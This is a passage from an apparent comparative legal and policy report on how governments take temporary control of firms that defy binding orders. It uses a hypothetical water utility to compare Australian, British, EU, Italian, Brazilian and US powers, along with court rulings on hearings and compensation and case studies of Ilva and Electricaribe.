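| United States, banks | A conservator | The whole bank, including shareholders' powers | Stay only if the conservator keeps them | None |

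### Doing the act in the firm's place

Substituted performance, such as sending a contractor to fit Aldermere's filter, suits an order that a competent outsider can carry out once. It is much less suitable for an order to take extra samples every week, because the state would have to stay involved. It also fails if the firm switches the filter off after the contractor leaves.

Australia has a power of this kind over computers. Parliament added it in 2021 as Part 3A of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, which covers ports, electricity, banking, food supply and other essential industries. *Government Assistance*, a guide by the government's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, describes the powers available when a serious incident threatens the national interest. With a minister's authorisation, the head of the Department of Home Affairs can demand information from the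 firm or direct it to take a particular step. If a direction would not be practical or effective, the department can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's electronic intelligence and cyber defence agency, to act on the firm's computers itself.

The minister must consult the firm before authorising the agency to act, and the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister must agree. The minister must also be satisfied that the firm is "unwilling or unable" to take all reasonable steps, and that the request is reasonably necessary, proportionate and technically feasible.

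Suppose Aldermere were in Australia, hackers broke into the computer that sets its chlorine dose, and the board refused to disconnect it. The agency could delete the hackers' program, disconnect the computer or take it away. It could not fit a water filter or dismiss the board, because it may carry out only computer-related acts. Each authorisation lasts no more than 20 days, although the minister can issue another.

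The test is the same for an unwilling firm and an unable one, so the minister need not decide whether the firm refused. The firm does not have to disobey an order first, because the minister can conclude in advance that a direction would not work. Conventus Law reports that a 2024 Act extended the assistance powers to all kinds of incidents. But CISC describes direct intervention as available only after a cyber incident, so after a flood the government could give the firm orders but could not use this power to carry them out.

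A firm cannot rely on Australia's main judicial review statute to challenge the use of these powers, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security oversees the agency, and the minister must give Parliament annual statistics on the use of the powers. CISC calls intervention an "absolute last resort". As of late 2026, the agency does not appear to have taken over the computers of an unwilling firm, so it is still unclear how the power would work against a firm that resisted.

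Britain's *Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025* also starts with control over specific acts but can go much further. A minister can direct the steelmaker to hire people, appoint officers or make payments, or not to start insolvency proceedings. If the minister acts in the firm's place, the minister can also enter the site by force, block the sale of the equipment and lend the company money.

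He formally controls only the equipment named in his notice, but keeping a blast furnace in safe use means buying ore and fuel, paying the workers and selling the steel, which is most of what a steelmaker does. His acts normally count as the company's own, so the company must pay for any fuel he orders.

The minister who writes a direction also judges whether the firm has followed it, so no outside body has to decide that the firm did wrong. The Department for Business and Trade says the Act is meant to deal with financially distressed owners who might close major plants without a plan, and the Act doesn't mention refusal of a regulator's order. The Constitution Society's *Anything but Ironclad* objects that the Act contains "disguised legislation" whose use Parliament does not scrutinise. Parliament passed the bill unamended in one day, 12 April 2025. *British Steel* (Markson, 2025) reports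 that the department's top official agreed with the intervention but could not vouch for its feasibility or value for money, because the government had to move so fast.

The government then kept the Scunthorpe furnaces running for 15 months while Jingye still owned the company. By May 2026, the government had provided £484 million in working capital, according to Outlook India's *Why Britain's Steel Nationalisation Is Triggering A Diplomatic Row With China*. Eastern Eye's *Why the UK has taken British Steel back into public ownership* (2026) cites a National Audit Office figure of about £1.3 million a day for running the works. Jingye had put its losses at about £700,000 a day, though the two figures may not cover the same costs.

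The power kept the furnaces burning in April 2025, as the government needed, but provided no way to end the intervention. The minister may give directions only to secure the "continued and safe use" of the named equipment, which is a weak legal basis for replacing old furnaces with electric ones. The government was also putting money into a company it did not own. The minister could try to recover his costs from British Steel and other companies in its group, but British Steel was losing money and its parent was in China.

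Talks with Jingye on a long-term rescue failed, and the state took ownership on 16 July 2026, the day after the Steel Industry (Nationalisation) Act became law.

### Putting a manager beside or above the board

European banking law is more precise about how far an outside manager displaces the board. Articles 27 to 29 of the Bank Recovery and Resolution Directive, EUR-Lex's *Directive 2014/59/EU* (2014), require each member state to give its bank supervisors a series of powers. If a bank breaks the main banking rules, or is likely to do so soon, the supervisor can require the board to draw up an action programme, call a shareholders' meeting or change the bank's strategy. The supervisor must set a deadline for each measure.

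If those measures are not enough, the supervisor can have some or all of the managers removed, provided the bank's finances have deteriorated significantly or there are serious breaches of the law or serious administrative irregularities. If the supervisor considers that replacing the managers would not be enough, it can appoint a temporary administrator. Missing a deadline under article 27 is not itself a listed ground for either step, but it gives the supervisor good evidence that milder measures have failed.

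The supervisor decides whether the administrator works with the board or replaces it. If the same rules applied to Aldermere, the supervisor could leave the directors in place and require them to get the administrator's consent before making any decision about water treatment. The directors would still handle billing, pensions and the vans. If they obstructed the work, the supervisor could change the terms and give the administrator all the directors' powers.

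The administrator answers to the supervisor, which can remove him at any time and for any reason, require reports from him and make certain acts subject to its prior approval. He must be qualified and free of conflicts of interest. The appointment lasts up to a year, and the supervisor can renew it only in exceptional cases and must justify the renewal to shareholders.

Shareholders keep their rights under company law, which limits what the administrator can do. He can run the bank, but shareholders can refuse to approve new capital where the law requires their vote. The directive's preamble seems to point the other way, since it says that shareholders should keep full responsibility and control "except when a temporary administrator has been appointed". EBA's *Powers of the temporary administrator* (2015) records a supervisor's question to the European Banking Authority about how that passage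 fits with the rule that the administrator's powers must comply with company law. EBA's *Appointment of Temporary Administrator* (2015) concerns whether the administrator may replace senior managers as well as the board, since article 29 mentions only the board. Leaving these points open is awkward because the people displaced may go to court.

The Commission's proposal to revise the regime, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Detailed Explanation of the Specific Provisions of the Proposal*, aimed to remove ambiguity about when supervisors may use these measures. The final directive took effect in May 2026, and member states have until 11 May 2028 to put it into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Early intervention measures, conditions for resolution and funding of resolution action (BRRD3)*.

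In Italy a judge can put an outside manager into an ordinary company. Legislative Decree 231/2001 makes a company liable for certain crimes that its managers or staff commit for its benefit, and in serious cases the judge can ban the company from the activity concerned. Under article 15, the judge instead appoints a commissioner to continue the activity if the company provides a public or necessary service and stopping it could seriously harm the public. The judge can do the same if the company is so large that closing it would badly damage local employment.

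The commissioner stays for as long as the ban would have lasted, normally between three months and two years. The judge defines his tasks and powers. He must set up procedures to prevent the same kind of crime, and he needs the judge's permission for anything beyond ordinary management, such as selling a plant. The state confiscates the profit from the activity during this time, so for the owners the result is close to a closure, but customers keep their service.

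The power requires evidence of a crime, so Aldermere's refusal to fit a filter would qualify only if it amounted to one of the offences the decree covers. A judge may appoint a commissioner before trial as a precaution, which shortens the wait. When the commissioner's term ends, the same owners get the business back, and the new procedures last only if the owners maintain them. When the Italian government wanted a commissioner for the Ilva steelworks in 2013, it issued a special decree instead of relying on article 15.

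### Running the whole business

In Brazil, the state often grants a private firm a concession, which is a contract to run a public service for a fixed period. *Lei 8.987* (1995), the general law on concessions, allows the public authority that granted the concession to intervene to ensure adequate service or compliance with the contract, the regulations and the law. The authority could probably intervene if the firm defied a regulator's lawful order.

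The authority intervenes by a decree that must name the intervenor and set the length, aims and limits of the intervention. It can take over before proving its case, but it must open proceedings within 30 days to establish the causes of the intervention and who was responsible. The firm has a full right to defend itself. If the proceedings are not finished within 180 days, the intervention becomes invalid. If the intervention had no legal grounds, the authority must return the service at once, and the firm keeps its right to compensation.

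If Aldermere were a Brazilian concession and the authority stepped in on 1 April, the authority would have to open proceedings by 1 May. If it opened them that day, it would have 180 days, until 28 October, to finish them. An intervenor could fit the filter in that time. The deadline applies to the proceedings, not the intervenor's stay, so an authority that had proved its case could keep the intervenor there for as long as the decree allowed.

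The intervention ends in one of two ways. The authority may return the service to the firm after the intervenor has accounted for his management. He remains responsible for his actions in the post, which discourages favours to friends but may also make him cautious about spending. Or the authority may terminate the concession. Grounds include failing to comply with penalties on time and ignoring a formal demand to put the service right. The authority must first give the firm details of its breaches and time to correct them. After termination, it can occupy the installations and run the service itself.

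A fixed deadline protects the firm from an intervention without proof, but it also gives the firm a reason to delay. If a concession holder fails to produce its records, the authority could run out of time. The law partly guards against this by giving the authority access to the firm's technical and financial data throughout the concession, even before any intervention.

Conservators of American banks take the most control from the firm. When the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation becomes conservator, it takes over by law the rights and powers of the bank and of its shareholders, directors and officers. A conservator appointed by the Comptroller of the Currency for a national bank also has the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers, unless the appointment limits them. The FDIC can dismiss managers, sell assets without a shareholder vote and abandon burdensome contracts. Shareholders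 can block an EU temporary administrator's request for new capital, but they would have no vote under an FDIC conservator.

The law sets no deadline for ending a conservatorship. The FDIC ran IndyMac Federal Bank, the successor to a failed Californian mortgage lender, for about eight months before selling it in March 2009. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose conservator has similar powers under a separate law, entered conservatorship in September 2008 and were still in it 16 years later. Both cases came from financial trouble rather than defiance of an order, but they suggest how long control can last when the official in charge has all the necessary powers and no deadline for leaving. A firm that refused a single order could in principle lose its independence for far longer than carrying out the order would take.

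### Staff, records and suppliers

Whoever takes control of a firm knows less about it than the people who already work there. Aldermere's new manager could order a filter on his first day, but he would need shift operators to tell him which valves stick, files showing where the pipes run, and a chemical supplier willing to keep delivering to a company that might not pay its bills. A contractor fitting one filter can manage with a key and a drawing, but officials need more of this help as they run more of the business, and the most when they run the whole firm.

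Dismissing the old managers removes the people who refused, but also some of the people who know how the firm works. During the American seizures, the government often kept the managers in place, as it did with the presidents of the steel companies in 1952. Many seizures lasted a few weeks, which was hardly enough time for an official to learn the business. Learning it is harder still in an industry that few outsiders understand, such as AI development.

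Some laws require people to help the state. The British steel Act lets the minister require assistance from anyone on the site and anyone who deals with the equipment or the company, including suppliers, hauliers and employees. Refusing without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Another company in the same group commits an offence if it deliberately obstructs the steelmaker in following a direction, though prosecuting a parent company in China would be difficult. Australia requires the firm to assist the agency and lets a police officer help, but the agency may not use force against a person.

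Compulsion works best for simple things, such as handing over a password or unlocking a gate. The British Act does not stop an engineer from resigning, and after that she may no longer be on the site or dealing with the company. Workers who stay can limit themselves to exactly what the official tells them to do, which helps little if the official doesn't know what to ask for. It would be hard to prove that a worker kept quiet about a faulty pump, and the pump would still need repair after a prosecution.

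Employees who want to help may worry that their old bosses will sue them later. The British Act bars such claims over anything a person does to comply with a direction or a request for assistance. In Australia, CISC says a firm following a direction gets immunity from civil claims. These protections cost the state little and probably persuade more people than the threat of prison, because they remove a reason for loyal employees to hesitate.

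Employees also need to know that they will be paid. The British minister can sign employment contracts and pay salaries, and many workers at Scunthorpe would otherwise have faced redundancy. Union leaders welcomed the later nationalisation and credited ministers with saving the industry, according to NDTV's *UK Nationalises British Steel, Takes Control From China's Jingye* (2026). The British case is therefore an easy test of whether staff will cooperate. A controller should expect less help at a firm whose employees think the board was right to refuse, or whose best people can find another job within a week.

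Suppliers respond mainly to money and contract terms. Many contracts let a supplier leave if an official takes over its customer, which could shut a business within days. American banking law stops most of a bank's counterparties from using such clauses. For the first 45 days of an FDIC conservatorship, counterparties generally also need the conservator's consent to end a contract over other defaults. There are exceptions, including certain financial contracts, and the conservator must still pay for what the bank uses.

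Records are the easiest of these things to secure in advance. Brazilian concession holders must give inspectors free access at any time to their works, equipment and accounts. In Australia, the government can demand information about an asset's vulnerabilities and its dependence on other systems before deciding whether to intervene. European supervisors can inspect a troubled bank on site while its own board still runs it. An authority that has used such powers for years can brief its appointee before he takes over. If the firm's offence was to keep inspectors out, the appointee will have to start with whatever records the old managers left behind.

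## Hearings for the firm and payment to its owners

Once an outside manager controls a firm's money and records, the owners may struggle even to hire a lawyer in its name. They have a better chance if they object early, by challenging the original decision, arguing against the takeover before it happens, or asking a court to undo it soon afterwards. If these fail or come too late, they can claim compensation.

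### Challenging the decision itself

If Aldermere persuades the High Court to quash the filter order, the state can no longer take over the firm for refusing it. But the judge can consider only legality and procedure, not whether a cheaper treatment would have worked.

That limit may conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Britain and most other European countries. Article 6 entitles people and companies to a fair hearing before an independent tribunal when a decision determines their civil rights. In *Capital Bank AD v. Bulgaria* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights repeated its rule that the tribunal must be able to examine every question of fact and law relevant to the dispute. But the Court accepted that a specialist regulator's opinion carries great weight, and that an appeal can go to an expert body instead of an ordinary court. An English judge who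 deferred to the Drinking Water Inspectorate on filters would therefore not necessarily breach the Convention.

Once the 42 days for an appeal have passed, Aldermere cannot dispute the order, even at the hearing on its takeover. That is harsh if the order was wrong, but a company that passed up a real chance to appeal has a weaker complaint than one that never had a chance.

### Two banks that could not defend themselves

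On 27 September 1993 the Czech National Bank, which regulated the country's banks, decided to place Credit and Industrial Bank under compulsory administration because its finances had repeatedly been unsatisfactory. The regulator said the decision could not be appealed. Three days later a court entered the decision in the companies register, and the administrator arrived and told the staff about it. From then on he replaced the board, and only he could act for the bank in court.

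The chairman and majority shareholder, Antonín Moravec, had a lawyer appeal anyway. The Prague Municipal Court considered the appeals against the takeover and its first extension, but checked only whether the register entries met the formal rules. It rejected the lawyer's appeal against a second extension because the administrator had not authorised him. The bank could contest the administrator's appointment only with the administrator's consent.

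In *Credit and Industrial Bank v. the Czech Republic* (2003), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that the bank had been denied effective access to a court. The Czech government argued that the takeover affected only the managers' rights, since the administrator did not have to use the bank's property any differently. The Court disagreed because the bank itself had lost the right to run its affairs through the board it had appointed. The Court normally expects a company's official representative to bring its case, but it let Moravec do so for the bank because the complaint was about that representative's appointment.

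Capital Bank in Sofia got a hearing, but the judges would not consider its main argument. In November 1997 the Bulgarian National Bank revoked Capital Bank's licence for insolvency, replaced its directors with two special administrators and asked a court to wind it up. Shareholders had tried to strengthen the bank by subscribing for new shares and paying with debts they had bought from its creditors. The National Bank had ordered Capital Bank to cancel the accounting entries for these payments, and no court could review that order or the loss of the licence.

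At the hearing in December, the administrators' lawyers argued that nothing showed the bank was insolvent, and a public prosecutor supported them. The Sofia City Court said the evidence was irrelevant because it needed to check only that the regulator had revoked the licence and that the court had a copy of the decision. It ordered the winding-up and appointed liquidators from the regulator's list. The liquidators did not appeal, but the prosecutor did, citing a report that the bank held more than $3 million in cash. The highest court eventually ruled that judges could not reopen the regulator's finding.

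The European Court found two breaches of the right to a fair hearing. The national judges had treated the regulator's finding as conclusive although no court could review it, and the people who represented the bank against the regulator depended on the regulator. The Court also found a breach of the bank's property rights, because the law gave the bank no protection against an arbitrary decision. It did not decide whether the bank was insolvent.

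The regulators in these cases acted because of the banks' finances, not because the banks had refused a final order. The rulings should still protect a firm that has refused one, since they rest on the firm's loss of control over its business. A court can also judge a refusal more easily than a bank's solvency, because an inspector can see whether Aldermere has fitted a filter, while valuing a loan book takes accountants.

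### What a lawful fast procedure needs

The Court accepted in *Capital Bank* that a regulator may sometimes need to act at once and without warning, but it objected to a law that ruled out any procedure in every case, urgent or not. Capital Bank's case did not look urgent, because the regulator had already restricted the bank's business and had a supervisor watching it for more than six months.

The Court suggested several faster alternatives, including a confidential hearing, strict time limits and a temporary suspension of the licence while the regulator considered the bank's objections. For Aldermere, a lawful emergency procedure might run as follows:

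- On Monday the state installs a manager without notice, because people are falling ill.
- On Tuesday it gives the old directors the inspectors' evidence and its reasons for not warning them.
- Within two weeks a judge, with an independent water engineer to advise, hears both sides. The judge decides whether the order was binding, whether Aldermere broke it and whether the danger justified taking control.
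- Until then, the manager may run the works and make the water safe, but may not sell the business.

The old directors would need to be able to choose the company's lawyers and pay them with its money. The Court did not specify who should pay, but a right to appear is of little use if the manager can refuse to pay the lawyers.

Capital Bank's case shows why the ban on sales matters. In October 2004 the bank asked the European Court to halt the sale of its entire business until the Court had ruled. The Court refused a week later. Another bank bought the business at the start of 2005, and Capital Bank ceased to exist in April. The buyer, claiming to be the bank's successor, then asked the Court to drop the case, but the Court ruled for Capital Bank in November.

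English special administration meets most of these tests, because the High Court hears the petition before it removes anyone. It is less clear that the steel Act does, since the minister himself decides whether the company has disobeyed him. A steelmaker could seek judicial review afterwards, and whether that was enough would depend largely on how closely the judge examined the facts. The Convention does not apply to India's law, which would do worse because section 18A itself does not require a hearing.

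### Undoing a takeover afterwards

A firm that gets no hearing before the takeover needs a court that can quickly return the business to it. American national banks have this recourse. A ruling years later may establish a principle without helping the firm much.

The Czech bank claimed 6.5 billion crowns, which the government put at about $200 million, and received €10,000 towards its legal costs. Capital Bank claimed more than $14 million plus 10 million Bulgarian levs and got no damages. In both cases the Court said it could not guess what would have happened if the bank had received a proper hearing. This is logical, since a fair court might have approved the takeover, but it means a government pays little for skipping the hearing.

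In *Korporativna Targovska Banka AD v. Bulgaria* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights again found that a Bulgarian bank had lost its licence without proper judicial review and had been unable to defend itself properly when the courts wound it up. The Sofia Globe reported that the Court considered reopening the proceedings an appropriate remedy in principle, but did not think the licence withdrawal necessarily had to be annulled.

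### What the state owes for temporary control

The U.S. Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation even when it takes property temporarily. An order that only restricts a business may not count as a taking. In 1942 a federal board ordered gold mines to close because they were not essential to the war, and the U.S. Supreme Court later held that the government owed the owners nothing. An American government that ordered Aldermere to stop using a reservoir would therefore be less likely to owe money than one that took over the waterworks.

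The Army took over a family laundry in Omaha in November 1942 and used it to wash soldiers' clothes until March 1946. It kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the owners stayed on as manager, but the company had no other plant and stopped serving its customers. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court approved both sums. It held that the right measure was the rent a willing tenant would probably have paid. The owners had asked for the fall in the property's market value, but the Court pointed out that under that measure, an owner whose property held its value would get nothing for years of use.

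The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the laundry could claim compensation for its customer lists and its customers' loyalty if it could prove that a buyer would have paid for them. The dissenters objected that the Army had never used the customer lists. The majority replied that compensation depended on the owners' loss, and the owners could not profit from their customers while the Army had the plant.

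That loss would be difficult to prove. The owners valued their physical property at about $650,000. Their average profits were only 6% of that, so the government argued that the customers added no value. The government's own experts valued the property at roughly $200,000 less, which raised the return to about 9% and made the owners' claim more plausible. A company that claims a high rent for its buildings may therefore weaken its claim for goodwill.

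### Who bears the losses

Pewee Coal's mine, one of the coal mines that Roosevelt seized in 1943, lost $36,128.96 while the government held it from May to October. A lower court awarded the company only $2,241.26, mainly to cover extra payments that the War Labor Board had recommended for miners. The company did not appeal for the rest, but the government appealed the entire award.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in 1951 by five votes to four, but the majority did not agree on a reason. Justice Black and three others thought that a government that runs a business against the owner's will should bear its losses, just as it may keep its profits. They thought this applied even if the owner would have lost more than the government did.

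Justice Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, thought that rule would be disastrous when the state took over a railway or mine that had been losing money for years. He would have made the government pay only for losses it caused. The four dissenters would have awarded nothing, because the company had not shown that government control left it worse off. Black's approach did not win a majority, so Reed's is the safer guide.

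Suppose Aldermere is American and profitable, and a manager runs it for six months. Another operator would have paid $20 million a year to lease the plant, and the established business is worth another $4 million a year. The manager also wrecks a pump, which costs $1 million to replace. The state owes $10 million in rent, $2 million for the use of the established business and $1 million for the pump, or $13 million in all, plus interest. The state also collects the water bills during those six months. If it makes an operating profit of $14 million before rent, that roughly covers what it owes.

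Now suppose Aldermere was already losing $2 million a month and nobody would have paid to lease it. It would have lost $12 million in six months under its old managers. Under the state's manager it loses $15 million, because the new filter costs $2 million to run and he gives the staff a $1 million pay rise that no law requires. The table applies the three opinions in the Pewee case to these losses.

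| Loss over six months | Black and three others | Reed | Four dissenters |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million that the firm would have lost anyway | State pays | Owners bear it | Owners bear it |
| $2 million to run the filter | State pays | Owners probably bear it | Owners probably bear it |
| $1 million for the pay rise | State pays | State pays | Owners bear it, unless they prove that the rise was avoidable |
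| State's total bill | $15 million | About $1 million | Probably nothing |

After a refusal, the filter is the most important item. Reed let Pewee recover the extra pay because the Board's recommendation had no legal force, so the money was spent "without legal or business necessity". The filter order is binding, and Aldermere would have had to pay for the filter if it had obeyed. Reed's reasoning therefore would not support compensation for it, but under Black's approach the state could have to pay for the filter the firm had refused to buy.

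### Trade secrets

A firm can also lose something valuable when a regulator learns its secrets, even if nobody takes over its buildings. The main American case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Pesticide makers had to send the Environmental Protection Agency test data before they could sell their products. Monsanto objected when Congress let the agency publish some of the data and use it when considering rivals' applications.

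The Supreme Court held that the Constitution could protect trade secrets as property. Whether the government owed compensation depended on what it had promised when it received the data. The law guaranteed confidentiality for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, so disclosing those secrets could be a taking. It gave no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, Monsanto knew that the agency might disclose the data and chose to submit it in return for permission to sell. The company could sue for any compensation due, but it could not use that claim to stop the programme.

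If Aldermere had invented a secret treatment process, the state could let its manager use the process to run the works while keeping it secret. Publishing the process would let rivals copy it, and the state could not make it secret again. An order giving the manager the firm's records should therefore specify who else may see them.

### Foreign owners

A foreign owner may also be able to take the state to international arbitration if the state has an investment treaty with the owner's home country. Many countries have signed such treaties. Tribunals can award money if a state has seized an investment unlawfully or treated it unfairly.

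The World Bank had financed repairs to the water system in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, on condition that a private company ran it. City Water, a local company set up by the British-German investor Biwater Gauff, got the contract, but relations broke down within two years. According to *Causation morality and quantum*, in May 2005 the authorities repudiated the contract, occupied City Water's premises, took over its management and deported its senior managers. Biwater Gauff claimed $19–20 million.

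The arbitrators agreed in 2008 that this was an unlawful expropriation, but they awarded no damages. ASIL's *ICSID Tribunal Finds Tanzania To Have Violated Bilateral Investment Treaty* explains that the two arbitrators in the majority thought all the loss the investor could have claimed for had happened before the seizure. The third, Gary Born, thought the seizure plainly caused an injury because it deprived City Water of its property early.

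Naturgy, a Spanish energy company, brought a claim over Colombia's takeover and later liquidation of its electricity distributor, Electricaribe. In 2021 the tribunal dismissed all its treaty claims, according to Transnational Dispute Management, and held that it had no power to hear Colombia's counterclaims. *Naturgy v. Colombia* (Patarroyo, 2021) highlights the tribunal's treatment of the police powers doctrine, under which a state generally owes no compensation for the effects of genuine, non-discriminatory regulation in the public interest.

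Neither investor recovered damages, but a government that took over a healthy company could not rely on these results. Tanzania's seizure was unlawful, but it owed no damages because Biwater's investment had already lost its value. If a state seized a profitable, foreign-owned Aldermere in the same way, most of the owner's loss would come after the seizure, and the state could owe large damages. The Colombian result suggests that a state is safer if it can show that it used a regulatory power for its proper purpose. However, the tribunal refused to hear the counterclaims, so a state may have to pursue the owner elsewhere to recover its own costs.

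### Should a firm that refused be paid?

Neither Pewee Coal nor the laundry was taken over for defying a binding order. Congress has sometimes chosen to pay even owners who did defy one, providing fair rent under section 18 of the Selective Service Act and compensation for nuclear plants the government takes over.

Paying the owners in full would weaken the threat of a takeover. In the earlier calculation, a takeover would cost Aldermere's owners 300 units. If the state paid back 240 of them, the board would have to think a takeover five times as likely for the threat to have the same effect. Aldermere could also have kept control of its business at any time by fitting the filter.

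If the firm's refusal cancelled all payment, officials could use a valuable business without paying for it, and would have a reason to stay after the filter was working. Small shareholders who had no say in the decision would also lose money. If the state wants to punish the refusal, it can impose a fine, which the firm can challenge separately.

A fairer rule would charge the firm for carrying out the order and for the manager's reasonable costs, then return the rest of what the business earned. If the profitable Aldermere made $14 million in six months, the filter cost $6 million and the manager cost $1 million, the company would get back $7 million, plus payment for the broken pump. If a court later found that the order had been unlawful, the company should get $13 million and the state should pay for the filter.

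A licence could set out these terms in advance. Black's opinion in the Pewee case allowed for an agreement that the government would neither keep the profits nor bear the losses. Monsanto lost part of its case because it had accepted known conditions in return for permission to sell. A company that took a licence on such terms would find it harder to claim more later. The terms would still have to be reasonable, and a clause letting the state keep all profits for as long as it chose would encourage the abuse that compensation is meant to prevent.

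## Whether takeovers secured compliance

A government that takes over a firm risks lawsuits and a compensation bill because it expects to get the refused decision carried out. The success of a takeover can be judged partly by whether the decision was carried out, whether the service continued, and how state control ended. The owners may get the firm back, another company may buy it, the state may keep it, or the firm may close.

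Takeovers with short, well-defined jobs, such as the rescue of 10 American nursing homes by temporary managers, have the best record. Takeovers of large companies have usually begun with a mix of defiance, debt and bad service, so it is harder to say what would have counted as compliance.

| Case | What the firm had failed to do | Did the state get it done? | Did the service continue? | How control ended |
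|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward, 1944–45 | Obey labour board orders | Only at the seized sites, while the government held them | Yes | Return to the owners |
| Ilva, from 2013 | Keep to its environmental permit | Mostly, after ten years, but much asbestos remained | Until October 2026, at much lower output | Sale, second takeover, then closure of the furnaces |
| Electricaribe, from 2016 | Supply reliable power and pay for it | No lasting cure | Yes | Liquidation, with two new operators |
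| Sanitas, from 2024 | Meet financial and service standards | No clear improvement | Yes | Return to the owners after a court ruling |
| Thames Water | Meet its licence and service duties | No takeover so far | Yes | Not applicable |

### Ilva's steelworks

In 2012 magistrates seized Italy's largest steel plant, the Ilva works in the southern city of Taranto, for serious environmental violations. According to Sky TG24's *Ex Ilva, la storia e il futuro incerto del complesso siderurgico*, the judge wrote that its managers had knowingly and deliberately kept polluting for profit. This was an accusation early in a criminal investigation, not a verdict, but it describes a refusal to follow the rules rather than an inability to.

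The seizure would have stopped the "hot area", where coke ovens and blast furnaces make the steel and cause most of the pollution, but the government issued a decree that let production continue. In June 2013, after breaches of the environmental permit, it put the company under a commissioner, Enrico Bondi. EU Law Analysis, a blog on European law, describes the special rules Italy wrote for the plant between 2012 and 2016. They let the environment minister authorise 36 more months of work under the old permit and put government-appointed administrators in control of the plant. The state had taken on the clean-up that the owners, the Riva family, had not done, and it could give itself more time to finish.

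Progress was slow. In *Cordella and Others v. Italy* (2019), brought by 180 current and former residents of the area, the European Court of Human Rights still called the clean-up essential and urgent. Italy reported that it had finished almost all the works in the environmental plan by September 2023, ten years after the takeover. In December 2024, the Council of Europe, whose ministers check that countries carry out the Court's judgments, noted this "with satisfaction".

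But the plant had also missed a deadline of 23 August 2023 for removing asbestos. Virgilio's *Cassazione, ex Ilva verso lo spegnimento degli altiforni* reports that 6,780 tonnes had been removed and 2,140 tonnes, about a quarter of the total, remained. In June 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a permit must cover every pollutant with more than a negligible effect on health or the environment. A Milan court had told the EU court that Ilva's special rules let the permit omit some. The commissioners replied in Acciaierie d'Italia's *EU Court ruling on facts no longer relevant* (2024) that the ruling concerned facts from 2013, and that investments such as covering the ore stockpiles had largely dealt with them.

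Eurometal's *Milan appeal court orders shutdown of ADI's hot area* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the appeal court gave ADI 90 days to stop the hot area, which could restart only after ADI removed all the asbestos and brought dust within the legal limits. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, rejected the companies' appeals in October. The state's advocate had argued that the order rested on flaws in the plant's 2025 permit and that nobody had established an actual danger to health, but the Court found the lower judges' assessment reasonable. Those judges had cited a rate of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, four times higher than expected. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure, so the figure reflects the plant's past more than the commissioners' work.

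The plant made 8 million tonnes of steel in 2012, according to *Ex Ilva, Meloni rischia di bruciarsi* in the party newspaper Avanti! Il Foglio's *Ilva set to shut down following the Milan Court of Appeal's ruling* (2026), an editorial critical of the government, put output by July 2026 at less than 1 million tonnes a year, against the 6 million the plant's permit allowed. This fall makes the environmental record look better than it was, because a plant making an eighth as much steel gives off less dust whatever its managers do. The fall also ruined the plant's finances. In February, SteelOrbis' *Acciaierie d'Italia requests further 12-month extension of extraordinary layoffs* (2026) reported that even an output of 1.5 to 1.8 million tonnes would not cover fixed costs. Il Foglio put the debt at €8 billion and the losses at €50 million a month.

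The state sold the works to the multinational ArcelorMittal in 2018, but by June 2024 government commissioners were in charge again. Workers cast the last steel on 8 October 2026, and the company asked for state-supported layoffs for 8,622 of its 9,626 employees. Il Post's *L'ex ILVA deve chiudere davvero* (2026) argued that the final ruling had made a sale practically impossible. But ten days later the commissioners had two bids, from the Italian group Arvedi and India's Jindal Steel International, according to Teleborsa's *ex Ilva, AdI ha ricevuto offerte solo da Jindal e Arvedi* (2026). Luzzi's *C'è l'italiana Arvedi a sfidare gli indiani di Jindal per l'ex Ilva* (2026) reports that Arvedi's offer depends on the approval of local people and institutions.

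The takeover and the decrees around it kept the furnaces going for 14 years after a judge first tried to stop them. Thousands of people kept their jobs, which was the government's main aim. But the takeover did poorly at enforcing the permit. The government wrote the rules, chose the managers and granted the extensions, so nobody inside the state had much reason to insist on the deadlines. An association of Taranto parents brought the lawsuit that closed the hot area.

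### Electricaribe and the company that replaced it

Electricaribe supplied electricity to Colombia's Caribbean coast and belonged to Naturgy, the Spanish company whose treaty claim failed in 2021. The Superintendent of public services took it over in November 2016 because its service was poor and it was not paying for the power it bought. Those problems look at least as much like inability to comply as refusal. The state kept the supply going, put the company into liquidation and in 2020 handed its network to two new operators, Afinia and Air-e.

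That is hard to count as a success because the new operators did not last. In September 2024 the Superintendent had to take over Air-e as well, and it was still under state control two years later, according to Infobae's *Air-e exigió al Centro Médico Adelita de Char y a otras clínicas* (2026).

*Dos años de intervención de Air-e* (Semana, 2026) reports that Air-e has had six state-appointed administrators in two years and that the company admits it did not make the investments it needed. The current administrator, Ramiro Castilla, told a hearing in October 2026 that Air-e runs short by about 520 billion pesos a month, takes in 48 pesos for every 100 it spends on power, and loses 32% of its electricity, much of it to theft (Caracol Radio, *Air-e reporta déficit mensual de $520.000 millones*, 2026). Castilla said that Air-e still meets the official quality standards, but unplanned power cuts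 are more than 40% above their 2025 level. The state already controlled Air-e in 2025, so the owners cannot be solely to blame for the increase, although they may have left behind a network that was bound to get worse.

The new Colombian government's dossier on its predecessor, summarised in Semana's *Intervención de Air-e, entre los casos de corrupción*, claims that investment fell almost to zero and lists suspicious contracts. These are a political opponent's allegations, and courts have not yet tested them.

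Air-e's customers still have power largely because other companies are paying for it. A circular that the Superintendent's office issued in December 2024 requires generators to keep supplying any company under state control, even if it does not pay them. Air-e owes them about 3 trillion pesos. Afinia, which is not under state control, has no such protection. At the start of December 2026, the market's administrator gave it eight days to pay 537 billion pesos or face supply cuts that could affect more than 50,000 customers, according to Caracol Radio's *Afinia y Air-e* (2026). The rule protects households, but it also hides how badly the takeover is going, because power cuts are the usual sign of a failing supplier.

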